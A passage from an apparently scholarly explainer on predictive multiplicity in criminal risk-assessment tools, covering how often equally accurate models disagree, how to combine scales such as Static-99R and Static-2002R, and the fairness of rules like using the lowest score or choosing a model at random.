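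Average self-consistency on the test set was 91%, and all 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of people. For the remaining 30%, some 560 people, self-consistency must have averaged about 70%, equivalent to a 64-to-14 split among the models. Most of these people had scores near the threshold, where a small change in weights can reverse a prediction. Agreement also stayed well above the theoretical minimum in smaller random pools of 5 to 25 models, within subgroups, and with tolerances of up to 5%. Singh and Castillo use the concentration of conflicts near the threshold as one argument for the lowest-score rule, which performed well on the same test set.

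These figures cover only the models that the search found, not every model that meets the criteria. Another checklist within 1% of the best might reverse the prediction for someone on whom all 78 agree. Ruling that out would require a separate search for each person, like the one by Marx and colleagues. The study covers only one prison system and one class of models, and it did not test how prison staff or judges would respond to the predictions.

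### How little agreement is possible

To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo calculated the lowest average self-consistency that a set of models can have at a given error rate. If r of K models misclassify a person, the other K − r are right, so r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total number of disagreeing pairs is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people.

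Let μ be K times the average error rate, which is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and let f be the fractional part of μ. Then

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − f(1 − f)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

Take five models with an average error rate of 30%:

- μ is 5 × 0.3, or 1.5, and f is 0.5.
- μ(K − μ) is 1.5 × 3.5, or 5.25. Subtracting f(1 − f), which is 0.25, leaves 5.
- Five models form 10 pairs, so the minimum is 1 − 5/10, or 50%.

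In this worst case, for half of the people, one of the five models is wrong, so 4 of the 10 pairs of models disagree. For the other half, two models are wrong, so 6 pairs disagree. On average, 5 pairs disagree. If all five models were instead wrong about the same 30% of people, they would agree about everyone.

The RisCanvi search started from models that misclassified about 35% of the test set. For 78 models with that error rate, the formula guarantees only about 54% agreement. The observed agreement was much higher, at 91%, because the models mostly made the same mistakes. This makes their predictions more consistent but doesn't help the people whom all the models misclassify.

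### Why the studies reach different figures

The main results, 44% ambiguity on COMPAS and 91% self-consistency on RisCanvi, measure different things. The 44% is better compared with the roughly 30% of people in Catalonia on whom the 78 models did not all agree.

| Study | Models | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues, full search | All linear models within one point of the best error rate | People whose prediction some model reverses | 44% |
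| Marx and colleagues, quick search | Competing models from a pool of 1,100 logistic regressions | People whose prediction some model reverses | 10% |
| Singh and Castillo | 78 points checklists | People on whom the models do not all agree | About 30% |
| Watson-Daniels and colleagues | Logistic regressions that fit nearly as well as the best | People whose estimate some model moves by 20 points or more | 51.4% |
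| Cooper and colleagues | 101 random forests from resampled data | People with self-consistency below 0.7 | About 50% |

The first two rows use the same COMPAS data, so the difference between them is due to the search. For the quick search, Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models with standard software, varying only the settings that keep the weights small. It found a discrepancy of 7%, compared with 17% for the other search. A quick search can prove that conflicts exist, but a low figure is weak evidence that they are rare. The RisCanvi search was more deliberate, but it looked for accurate and fair models, not for models that disagree.

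Constraints on the models probably also affect how often they conflict. The RisCanvi models could not have negative weights and had to have similar error rates across groups, while the COMPAS models only had to be accurate. Singh and Castillo suggest that these requirements shrank the set of admissible models and so reduced conflict. They did not repeat the search without the constraints to test this.

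In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) point out that ambiguity and discrepancy can only stay the same or rise as a set of models grows, whereas self-consistency can rise or fall. In the example with five defendants, adding five copies of Model 1 would raise average self-consistency from 0.68 to 0.80. Ambiguity would remain 60%, because Q, R and S would still have conflicting predictions. A developer could therefore make an instrument look more stable by adding near-duplicate models to the set.

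Most studies also hold many of the developer's choices fixed. Ganesh and colleagues list choices about how to clean the data, which inputs to include and how to select the final model. Some of these choices are deliberate, some follow habit, and some are as arbitrary as the number that starts a random process. Studies that vary only the weights will miss conflicts that arise from these other choices.

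The names of the measures also vary. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) uses "ambiguity" for the average width of the range of estimates. By that definition, the ambiguity for the five defendants is 13.8 percentage points, not 60%.

Haghighat and colleagues also show that a developer can remove nearly all measured disagreement after training. They trained 25 models of several types on 6,172 COMPAS records. Their method finds the two models that differ most and the group of people for whom one gives clearly higher estimates than the other. It then checks which model fits that group's actual outcomes worse, and shifts that model's estimates towards the outcomes and the average of all the models. It keeps the change only if the fit improves, then moves on to the next pair.

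On COMPAS, this procedure cut the share of estimates more than five points apart by 99.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.7% compared with averaging the models. The models then agreed almost completely but were no better at predicting new arrests. A developer who reports the level of agreement after such a procedure should also report the level of agreement before it, because the later figure doesn't show how much the original models differed.

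### Auditing individual predictions

A developer who can't search the whole Rashomon set can still check individual predictions with a small pool of models. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a score for deciding which cases to send to a human reviewer. The score is the distance between the models' average estimate and the threshold, minus the average amount by which the models' estimates change when the inputs change slightly. Cases with low scores go to review.

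Banerjee and colleagues use a threshold of 50%, but their method also works with the 40% threshold in the example. R's average estimate is 43.2%, which is 3.2 points from the threshold. If small changes in the inputs move the estimates by 4 points on average, R's score is 3.2 − 4 = −0.8. T's average is 72.2%, so with the same sensitivity T's score is 32.2 − 4 = 28.2. If every case with a score below zero goes to review, R's case is reviewed but T's is not.

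Banerjee and colleagues tested how many models such a check needs by training pools of 100 similarly accurate models and drawing smaller groups from them 500 times. On one task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, about 40% of the wrong predictions went unreviewed with a single model, about 25% with three models, and about 15% with all 100. Using more than about ten models made little further difference.

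The tests used text, income and bank-marketing data, so they do not show how many models a court instrument would need. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that the reviewer always gets the right answer. That is reasonable for comparing written sentences, but a judge who reviews a risk score doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend. And the check can miss errors that the models share, because it gives a high score when they are confidently wrong in the same way.

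### What a developer should report to a court system

Marx and colleagues argue that developers should report predictive multiplicity as routinely as they report error rates. A single percentage isn't enough, because it depends so heavily on the models and the measure. To make the figures usable, a developer would need to give a court system at least the following:

- The outcome and data, the class of models, any constraints on them, the tolerance, and how the search worked. If the search was partial, the developer should say that the true ambiguity and discrepancy may be higher.
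- Ambiguity and discrepancy for several tolerances, on people who were not in the training data. Ambiguity shows how many people the choice of model could affect, and discrepancy shows how many predictions one switch could change.
- The same figures at the threshold that the court actually uses. With a threshold of 50% instead of 40%, the five models in the example would conflict only over R.
- Results for each demographic group, with the number of people in it. The RisCanvi data contain only 655 releases of women, for example, so estimates for them are less certain than those for men.
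- Error rates among the people on whom all the models agree, so that nobody mistakes agreement for accuracy.

Ambiguity and discrepancy describe a whole dataset, so they can help a court system decide whether to adopt an instrument, but a judge can't use them to determine whether a particular defendant's score is stable. To make that possible, the developer would have to keep the competing models and compute the defendant's own viable prediction range and self-consistency. R's range would be 36% to 52%, with a self-consistency of 0.4, and T's would be 66% to 80%, with a self-consistency of 1.

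## Whether averaging several instruments predicts better than the best one

When several scores for one person differ, their average usually predicts better than a typical single score, because some of the errors cancel out. Whether it also predicts better than the best single score depends on how similar the instruments' errors are and how much the instruments differ in accuracy.

### How much error averaging removes

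Suppose each score equals the person's true risk plus an error. The errors of k instruments all have the same variance, and any two of them have a correlation of r. The error of the average then has this share of one instrument's error variance:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The formula comes from adding up the k errors. The variance of their sum is the total of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, and each covariance is r times as large as a variance. Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides its variance by k².

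For three instruments:

- If r is 0.8, the share is (1 + 1.6) / 3, so 87% of the error variance remains.
- If r is 0.3, the share is (1 + 0.6) / 3, so 53% remains.

As more instruments are averaged, the share of error variance that remains approaches r, the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging even fifty instruments would leave more than 80% of the error variance.

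Instruments built on criminal history are probably close to the first case. They use the same criminal record, so a missing conviction can lower every score. They also leave out the same information, such as whether a man has stopped drinking. Static-99R includes all four items of the RRASOR, an older and shorter scale for sexual reoffending, and shares several more with Static-2002R. Public Safety Canada's *The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction* (2011) reports a correlation of about 0.93 between Static-99R and Static-2002R, and about 0.70 between the RRASOR and either of them.

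Those correlations are between scores, which move together partly because they track the same true risk. If true risk accounts for half the variance in each score, a correlation of 0.93 between scores implies a correlation of 0.86 between their errors, from (0.93 − 0.5) / 0.5. Averaging Static-99R and Static-2002R would then remove only 7% of the error variance.

It is even harder for an average to beat the best instrument when the instruments differ in accuracy. If two instruments' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their scores beats the better one only if the weaker instrument's typical error (the standard deviation of its errors) is less than about 11% larger than the better one's. With a correlation of 0.3, that limit rises to 46%.

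### Four ways to combine scores

An evaluator can compute a simple average without outcome data. The evaluator puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting a group's mean on each instrument and dividing by its standard deviation, and then averages the results. In one Public Safety Canada sample of 702 men under community supervision, the mean was 2.4 on Static-99R (standard deviation 2.4) and 3.5 on Static-2002R (standard deviation 2.5). A man who scores 4 on both is 0.67 standard deviations above the first mean and 0.20 above the second, so his average is 0.43. This average shows how he compares with the group, but it isn't a probability. The method also gives a weak instrument as much influence as a strong one.

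If the instruments already give probabilities for the same outcome, an evaluator can average them. The defendant with bail scores of 28%, 41% and 55% has an average of 41.3%, just over the court's 40% threshold. After recalibration lowers instrument C's score from 55% to 34%, the average falls to 34.3%. Averaging can't replace the checks on outcome, period and population, because one badly calibrated score can move the average across the threshold.

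**A weighted average** gives more influence to instruments with smaller errors and less to near-duplicates. To set the weights, a developer needs data on people with known outcomes and scores on every instrument. The best weights can be very sensitive to small differences in accuracy. For example, if two instruments have an error correlation of 0.8, they should get equal weight when their typical errors are equal, but the weaker one should get no weight when its typical error is 25% larger, and a negative weight when the gap is wider than that.

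**A refitted regression** takes the instruments' scores as inputs and finds the weights that best fit the observed outcomes. It produces a probability and can correct for overlap between the instruments. Its main weakness is overfitting, where some weights reflect chance patterns in the sample and won't hold for new people. Public Safety Canada published such weights but, for that reason, advised evaluators not to use them in practice. It also rejected a proposal by Vrieze and Grove (2010) for a "superscale" with existing scales as its items. A superscale would need its own manual and validation, and evaluators would have to score nearly identical items repeatedly.

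**A machine-learning ensemble** combines many models. Banks, Robbins and colleagues (2004), in *Multiple-Models Approach to Violence Risk Assessment Among People With Mental Disorder*, built ten decision trees from data on psychiatric patients, each starting with a different risk factor. Each tree classified a patient as low, average or high risk, and the patient's score was the sum of the results. The combination was significantly more accurate than a single tree model, and combining five trees was as accurate as combining ten.

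Combining trees was meant to reduce overfitting, but the predictions were still much less accurate for new patients. The expected violence rate in the high-risk group was 64%, but only 35% were violent within 20 weeks of discharge, or 49% under a broader definition of violence. In the low-risk group, the expected rate was 1% and the observed rate was 9%. An ensemble is also harder to explain in court, since an expert would have to trace a defendant's path through every tree.

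Averaging competing models can also fail to beat the best one. In a study of 25 COMPAS models by Haghighat and colleagues, picking a model at random for each person was 3.3% less accurate than averaging all 25. But using the single model that had done best on a separate set of records was 0.4% more accurate than averaging. Across four datasets, the best single model was more accurate than averaging on three and 0.06% less accurate on the fourth.

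### How an average of calibrated scores can be miscalibrated

Suppose 400 defendants fall into four groups of 100. Instrument A counts only a long criminal record, and instrument B counts only unstable housing.

| Group | New arrests | A | B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 10% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Long record only | 40% | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| Unstable housing only | 40% | 25% | 55% | 40% |
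| Both factors | 70% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Both instruments are calibrated. Of the 200 people with a long record, 110 have a new arrest, which matches A's 55%. The same is true of B for people with unstable housing. But the average of the two is correct only for the people on whom A and B disagree. It is 15 points too low for people with both factors and 15 points too high for people with neither.

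This happens because A and B rely on different evidence. When both scores are high, the combined evidence justifies a higher estimate than either instrument gives alone. A regression fitted to these outcomes would produce the rule A + B − 40 percentage points, which gives the right rate for all four groups. The problem is smaller when the instruments share most of their evidence, because the second score then adds little to the first.

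### The dispute over scales for sexual reoffending

Forensic psychologists have debated combining scores mainly for men convicted of sexual offences. Seto (2005) tested four scales, including the RRASOR and Static-99, on 215 men and found that adding one scale to another did not improve the prediction of sexual reoffending. He recommended choosing the best scale. Public Safety Canada objects that the sample was small. At the 12% reoffending rate in its own data, 215 men would include only about 26 reoffenders. The agency also objects that the RRASOR was the best scale in Seto's study, whereas most other studies have found it weaker than the alternatives.

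Babchishin, Hanson and Helmus (2012), in *Even highly correlated measures can add incrementally to predicting recidivism among sex offenders*, used a much larger dataset of 7,491 men in 20 samples. All the men had scores on the RRASOR and Static-99R, and 2,609 of them, in seven samples, also had Static-2002R scores. Public Safety Canada published an earlier account of the same research in 2011, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

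Static-99R and Static-2002R predicted sexual reoffending almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.684 and 0.686, but each added predictive information to the other. Among men with the same Static-2002R score, each extra point on Static-99R was associated with a 14% higher rate of sexual reoffending over time (95% CI 4% to 25%). Among men with the same Static-99R score, each extra point on Static-2002R was associated with a 12% higher rate (95% CI 3% to 23%).

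The report also shows how often men reoffended when the two scales placed them in different bands. "Low" meant less than half the typical man's reoffending rate, and "high" meant about twice the typical rate or more. The last column below is the average of the overall rates for the two bands.

| Static-99R | Static-2002R | Men | Sexual reoffending | Average of the two bands' rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
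| Low | Low | 244 | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Moderate | Low | 160 | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Moderate | Moderate | 1,360 | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Moderate | High | 49 | 20.4% | 21.9% |
| High | Moderate | 285 | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| High | High | 506 | 34.4% | 31.6% |

Five more men were low on Static-99R and moderate on Static-2002R, and none of them reoffended. In the two groups that were moderate on one scale and high on the other, the observed rates were close to the average. When both scales gave a high result, the rate was slightly above the average, as in the example with A and B. The figures don't account for differences in follow-up time, and with only 49 men in one group, chance alone could move its rate by about 11 points in either direction.

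In these data, men rated moderate on one scale and high on the other reoffended at about twice the rate of men rated moderate on both, and at about two-thirds the rate of men rated high on both. Conflicting ratings therefore helped distinguish levels of risk, whereas Vrieze and Grove had argued that a conflict between two similar scales is a reason to doubt both.

Adding a second scale can improve prediction even when it measures nothing new. All four items in the RRASOR are already in Static-99R, yet adding the RRASOR improved the prediction of sexual reoffending. The gain must therefore come from giving those four items more weight. But among men with the same Static-99R score, each extra point on the RRASOR went with a 17% lower rate of violent reoffending. Public Safety Canada suggests that subtracting the RRASOR score would predict violence better than averaging it in. It attributes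 this to the RRASOR's emphasis on sexual deviance, whereas violence in general depends more on antisocial behaviour.

These results show that the scales add to each other statistically, but not that an average is much more accurate than Static-99R alone. Babchishin and colleagues found that averaging scores ranked men better than taking the highest score and was better calibrated than taking either the highest or the lowest, but those rules are easier to beat than the best single scale.

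In *Interpreting multiple risk scales for sex offenders* (2013), Lehmann, Hanson and colleagues averaged each man's risk ratios and tested the method on 940 men over nine years. The man in the earlier example who scored 4 on both Static scales has ratios of 1.94 and 1.38, which average 1.66. For sexual reoffending, the method predicted 93 reoffenders for every 100 observed, with a 95% confidence interval of 79 to 109. Its AUC was 0.73.

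The confidence interval for that AUC, 0.69 to 0.77, includes the values of about 0.70 that Babchishin and colleagues found for single scales. For violent and general reoffending, the combinations ranked men no better than Static-99R or Static-2002R alone, and sometimes worse. The case for averaging is therefore limited to sexual reoffending and is stronger for calibration than for ranking. Hanson created or co-created all three scales and worked on both studies, so tests by independent researchers would be useful.

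Evidence on other instruments is thinner. Public Safety Canada describes Lloyd's 2008 study of 391 men, in which a combination of several scales and structured guidelines predicted sexual reoffending best, although the large number of inputs may have led to overfitting. In a 2008 study of 105 young people by Welsh and colleagues, one instrument added predictive information beyond two others, but one of those two added none beyond the first.

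In *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, Helmus (2021) concludes from later work that using several scales improves prediction, usually by a small amount. She cites two meta-analyses in which scales of changeable risk factors improved prediction when added to scales of fixed ones. One found that Static-99R and STABLE-2007, the instrument for treatment needs, each improved prediction when added to the other. This fits the formula, since instruments with different inputs should have less similar errors. But she writes that researchers haven't fully established how to combine scales, and that a small gain may not justify the extra time.

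### Whether prediction is worse for people on whom instruments disagree

An average can be well calibrated for people with conflicting scores and still be a poor guide to which of them will reoffend. Of the 334 men whom one Static scale rated moderate and the other high, 21.9% reoffended. The average predicts that rate well, but the group's rate doesn't distinguish the 73 men who reoffended from the rest.

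Mills and Kroner (2006), in *The effect of discordance among violence and general recidivism risk estimates*, studied this problem with 209 prisoners and four instruments. These were the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised; the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which includes problems that can change; the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide; and the General Statistical Information on Recidivism scale, a Canadian scale of fixed facts.

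When the instruments disagreed, every instrument except the Canadian scale predicted less accurately. The evidence for this was strongest for the first two, whose link with reoffending varied with the amount of disagreement. Mills and Kroner suggest that evaluators should be cautious when instruments conflict and may need to rely more on the one based on history.

Mills and Kroner's sample is too small to settle the matter. According to Public Safety Canada, they also found that using instruments together improved prediction among the 140 men with similar scores but not among the 69 with conflicting scores. With only 69 men, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. A history-based scale also has the drawback that it can't reflect progress in treatment.

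### Using disagreement to correct the models

Averaging leaves the original models unchanged, whereas *Reconciling individual probability forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) uses disagreement between models to find and correct their errors. As Haghighat and colleagues describe the method, a developer looks for a group of people on whom two models differ substantially. The two models can't both match the group's observed rate, so the developer corrects at least one of them, then repeats the process with other groups.

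Two calibrated instruments can both be wrong about the people they disagree about. In the example with A and B, people with only a long record have an estimated chance of a new arrest of 55% from A and 25% from B, but 40% of them are arrested again. The developer can correct this by lowering A's estimates for the group and raising B's, each by 15 points. Once the estimates for people with only unstable housing are corrected in the same way, A and B agree about everyone.

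The corrected estimates are 25%, 40%, 40% and 55%, the same as the simple average. Because A and B never disagreed about people with both factors, the estimate for them is still 55%, although 70% of them have a new arrest. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that reconciliation alone doesn't correct errors that the models share.

Their version, which nearly eliminated disagreement among the 25 COMPAS models, adjusts a model's estimates for a group toward both the group's observed rate and the average of all the models. Suppose the less accurate model of a pair gives a group an average of 30%, the observed rate is 45%, and all the models together average 38%. With equal weight on the two targets, the correction is half of the 15-point gap plus half of the 8-point gap, or 11.5 points, which raises the estimate to 41.5%.

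Each correction must reduce the average squared gap between estimates and outcomes in that group. This gap can't fall below zero, so the process eventually stops. But the check uses the same records used to set the correction, and a group can have as few as 15 people. An observed rate of 45% among 15 people has a margin of error of about 25 points, so some corrections may reflect chance.

Haghighat and colleagues also tested two other methods, which can be used with reconciliation or separately:

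- Local patching finds past cases that resemble the person and checks whether a model's errors for them mostly run in one direction. If they do, it shifts the person's estimate to compensate. This could correct the shared error for defendants with both factors in the example. On COMPAS, however, patching alone reduced accuracy by 1.8% compared with averaging. Haghighat and colleagues suspect that using only five similar cases led to overfitting.
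- Outlier correction changes the recorded outcomes of cases that the models confidently get wrong, and then retrains the models. In the experiments it reversed 2% of the training outcomes. Combined with reconciliation, it raised COMPAS accuracy by 0.3% and reduced disagreement by 57%.

Outlier correction is hard to defend for reoffending data. When the data show that someone with a low score was arrested again, the record may be wrong, or the models may have failed to predict a real arrest. Changing the record to "no arrest" makes the models agree more by removing evidence that they were wrong.

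A developer could use the reconciled estimates to train one simple model, so that a court receives a single score it can inspect. All of these methods require every model's estimates for the same people, and those people's outcomes. A developer with many competing models has those data, but a court that uses instruments from different makers usually wouldn't have them unless it scored its own past cases on every instrument.

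### When one good instrument is enough

A second score is least useful when it nearly duplicates the first and the first is far from the threshold. Suppose a defendant scores 10% and the threshold is 40%. The second score would have to be at least 70% to raise the average to the threshold, which is unlikely if the two instruments share most of their inputs.

Static-99R and Static-2002R show the same pattern. Of the 249 men who scored low on Static-99R, 244 also scored low on Static-2002R, and none scored high. Of the 791 who scored high on Static-99R, 285, or 36%, scored only moderate on Static-2002R. A service with limited time would therefore learn more by adding Static-2002R for men with high Static-99R scores than for men with low ones.

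One instrument is also preferable when the others predict the outcome less well. For violent reoffending, Public Safety Canada recommends scales designed to predict it, such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, over the three scales for sexual reoffending. Helmus gives further reasons not to average, such as poor data behind one scale's percentages or differences between the person being assessed and the people on whom researchers tested the scale. For example, a scale that handles age badly shouldn't count as much as the others in the assessment of a man over 60.

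According to Helmus, Babchishin and colleagues recommended using both Static-99R and Static-2002R for decisions with serious consequences, such as detention after a prison sentence. A simple average is reasonable for that pair because the scales measure similar things and are about equally accurate. When two scales measure different things, Public Safety Canada advises evaluators to combine them only if research supports a particular way of doing so. Without that research, it recommends relying on the scale in which the evaluator has the most confidence.

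## Rules for settling a conflict between scores

When scores conflict, a court system could average them, use the middle, lowest or highest score, pick a model at random, or give the judge no score. For a person near the threshold, the choice of rule can determine the recommendation.

### Six rules applied to one defendant

The table shows the result of each rule for the defendant with scores of 28%, 41% and 55%, in a court with a threshold of 40%. It also shows the results after recalibration lowers instrument C's score from 55% to 34%.

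| Rule | Original scores | Over 40%? | C recalibrated | Over 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 41.3% | Yes | 34.3% | No |
| Median | 41% | Yes | 34% | No |
| Lowest score | 28% | No | 28% | No |
| Highest score | 55% | Yes | 41% | Yes |
| Random choice of model | 28%, 41% or 55% | Two times in three | 28%, 41% or 34% | One time in three |
| Withhold the score | None | No result | None | No result |

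Three of these rules work like votes. Under the lowest-score rule, a person counts as high risk only if every model puts them over the threshold. Under the highest-score rule, one model is enough. With an odd number of models, the median gives the same result as a majority vote. The mean doesn't work like a vote, because one extreme score can outweigh the others. For example, if the threshold is 40% and the scores are 28%, 39% and 55%, the mean is 40.7%, so the person counts as high risk even though two of the three models put them below the threshold.

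The choice of rule can greatly change how many people are classed as high risk. Among the men whom Barbaree and colleagues scored on five instruments, the highest-score rule would have classed 55% as high risk and the lowest-score rule 3%.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

Any threshold implies a view of how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability of a new arrest. Let R be the harm of restricting someone who would not have been arrested again, and L the harm of releasing without stricter conditions someone who is then arrested.

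- If the court imposes the conditions, the expected cost is (1 − p)R.
- If it doesn't, the expected cost is pL.

Imposing the conditions therefore has the lower expected cost when

p > R / (R + L).

A threshold of 40% suits a court that considers a wrongful release 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful restriction, because 1 / (1 + 1.5) is 0.4. If the court considers a wrongful restriction twice as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. None of the defendant's three scores reaches 67%, so the conflict would no longer affect the recommendation.

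The threshold should also be higher for more harmful measures. Detention harms a person much more than a weekly phone call does, so R is larger. The formula also assumes that the conditions always prevent the new arrest. If they prevent only half of such arrests, restricting people achieves half as much, and the 40% threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 0.75), or 57%.

If the threshold already reflects the harm of wrongful restriction, the lowest-score rule counts that harm twice. Its supporters therefore need evidence that the rule predicts better or a separate argument from fairness, and Singh and Castillo offer both.

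### The lowest-score rule on the RisCanvi data

Singh and Castillo tested several rules on their 78 points-based checklists, using data on the 1,881 people released from Catalan prisons in 2019. They compared the rules on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of reoffenders correctly classed as high risk and the share of non-reoffenders correctly classed as low risk. Using each person's lowest score gave higher balanced accuracy than combining the models in an ensemble, picking a model at random for each person, or using the highest score.

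The table also shows three single models. One is a checklist trained without the search for similar error rates across groups. CatBoost combines many decision trees, and an outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with this type of model. False positives are the share of non-reoffenders classed as high risk, and false negatives are the share of reoffenders classed as low risk.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
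|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-score rule | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| Single checklist | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| RisCanvi as currently used | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |

The lowest-score rule and the single checklist have almost the same balanced accuracy but make different mistakes. About 545 people in the test group reoffended and about 1,336 did not. Compared with the checklist, the rule wrongly classed about 203 fewer people as high risk but missed about 77 more reoffenders, so it avoided 2.6 false alarms for each additional miss. A court system that considers a miss 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer the rule, while one that considers it three times as bad should prefer the checklist.

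### Whether a higher threshold would do as well

The rule's advantage may have little to do with disagreement between models. Reoffenders made up about 55% of the training data but only 29% of the test group. The single checklist classed about 55% of the test group as high risk, nearly twice the share who reoffended. Any method that lowered the scores would have corrected some of that excess.

The difference in base rates can't be the whole explanation, because the training procedure gave reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal weight. Another possible cause is that the training data from 2015 to 2018 included only people who had reoffended. If staff began recording more problems during those years, a model could associate the extra recorded problems with reoffending and score everyone released later too high.

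Between the training data and the test group, the single checklist's false positive rate rose from 26.1% to 43.0% and its false negative rate fell from 22.4% to 17.0%, as would be expected if scores had shifted upwards both for people with the predicted outcome and for people without it. On the training data, the lowest-score rule was less accurate than the single checklist, with a balanced accuracy of 73.6% against 75.8%.

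Singh and Castillo also say the rule succeeded partly because non-reoffenders were missing from the training data, and partly because most people don't reoffend. They argue that any training data that include recent releases will have the same gap. Leaving out the incomplete years made their models less accurate. But a developer could also correct for the gap by raising the threshold on one model, which Singh and Castillo did not test.

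A rough calculation suggests that raising the single checklist's threshold would work about as well as the rule. If the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders form two bell curves of equal width, the checklist's error rates on the test group imply that their centres are 1.13 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold until false positives fell to 27.8% would then increase false negatives to about 29%, slightly below the rule's 31.1%.

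Real scores may not follow bell curves, so a developer should compare the two approaches on real data. The developer could use one year's releases to choose the higher threshold for a single model, then compare that model with the lowest-score rule on the next year's releases. The model should be one of the 78, because they had already passed the search for similar error rates across groups.

### Doubt in the defendant's favour

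The fairness argument rests on *favor rei*, the legal principle that doubt should benefit the defendant. Singh and Castillo apply it to prisoners on whom the models disagree. A wrongly high score can keep a prisoner from getting parole, and Spanish law treats the assessment as uncertain, since Article 67 of the 1979 prison law requires a "probability judgment" about the person's future behaviour as release approaches.

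Singh and Castillo also argue that prisoners have little chance of contesting a score. Neither prisoners nor the staff who assess them can usually see how the model weights its inputs, so a prisoner can't show that an equally good model would have given a lower score. The lowest-score rule gives the prisoner that lower score without an appeal. Each result also still comes from one checklist that an expert can explain, unlike an average of 78 checklists.

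The rule's drawback is that it protects the public less well. It misses 31 of every 100 reoffenders, compared with 17 for the single checklist. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this drawback but point out that the current RisCanvi misses far more. That comparison makes the rule look better than it should, because RisCanvi classes only about 8% of the test group as high risk and the rule about 40%. A model that flags more people will usually miss fewer reoffenders.

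They describe the rule as placing the burden of the conflict on the institution instead of the individual, but any additional crimes would also harm individuals.

*Favor rei* is also an awkward fit for predictions, because it usually concerns doubt about what a person has already done. Applied to risk scores, it helps a person only when the models conflict, however uncertain that person's future is. At a threshold of 40%, someone given 45% by all 78 models is still classed as high risk, despite being more likely than not to stay out of trouble. If 77 models give someone 60% and one gives 39%, the rule classes that person as low risk.

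### How leniency grows with the number of models

Adding a model to the approved set can lower a person's lowest score but can never raise it. Suppose each of K independent models has a 0.9 probability of classing a person as high risk. The chance that at least one model classes the person as low risk is

1 − 0.9^K.

That is 27% for three models and 88% for twenty. The effect is weaker in practice because competing models make many of the same mistakes. The 78 RisCanvi models, for example, agreed on nearly 70% of people. But the effect is always in the same direction, so whoever decides how many models to approve also decides how lenient the system is. Accepting a wider range of accuracy has a similar effect because it lets more models in.

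The lowest score is also a biased estimate. Suppose the models' errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of three scores will be about 4 points too low on average, and the lowest of twenty about 9 points too low. A judge who receives the defendant's 28% under this rule shouldn't read it as the best estimate of the chance of a new arrest.

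A court system using the rule could limit these problems by fixing the approved set of models in advance and then using outcome data to choose the threshold. It could also replace the lowest score with a low percentile, such as the 10th. Unlike the lowest score, a percentile stabilizes as the number of similar models grows.

Using the lowest score is riskier when the instruments come from different makers, because an instrument that underestimates nearly everyone's risk would determine most of the results. In tests of scales for sexual reoffending, Babchishin and colleagues found that averages were better calibrated than the lowest score.

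### When an arbitrary choice of model is a wrong

Many proposals for handling conflicts assume that it is unfair to let the choice between equally good models determine what happens to someone. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman disagree, at least about isolated decisions. They think the wrong lies in excluding the same person repeatedly. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument with an example from hiring. One employer with odd criteria does an applicant little harm, because other employers have different criteria. But if every employer uses the same software, an applicant whom it misjudges can't get a job anywhere.

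In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept Creel and Hellman's definition of an arbitrary model as one that doesn't serve the decision-maker's purpose. By that definition, no model in the Rashomon set is arbitrary, because each serves the purpose about as well as the best one. Relying on a single model can still be unfair if many decisions repeat its mistakes, or if it disregards a person's claim to what is being distributed.

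Courts are more like the shared-software case than the single-employer case. A defendant can't choose a court that uses a different instrument, and if the local instrument overestimates someone's risk, that person may face the same error at every later hearing. Isolated arbitrary decisions are also more objectionable in court than in hiring, because a state that restricts someone's liberty owes that person a good reason, while employers may have wide freedom to choose whom they hire.

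### Choosing a model at random

If the wrong lies in repeating the same result, choosing a model at random could reduce it. Jain and colleagues report that Creel and Hellman recommend this for competing models. With a new draw at each hearing, the defendant with scores of 28%, 41% and 55% would exceed the threshold at about two hearings in three, instead of at all or none of them. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish such deliberate randomness from the uncontrolled arbitrariness of ordinary model development. Drawing only once, when the court adopts its instrument, would not help, because everyone would then face the same model.

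*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) makes a different argument for random selection, based on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. When there isn't enough of something for everyone with a claim to it, a lottery respects the claims of those who miss out by giving them a chance. This could apply to a treatment programme with 25 places and 60 suitable people. It doesn't apply to bail in the same way, because releasing one defendant doesn't take a place from another.

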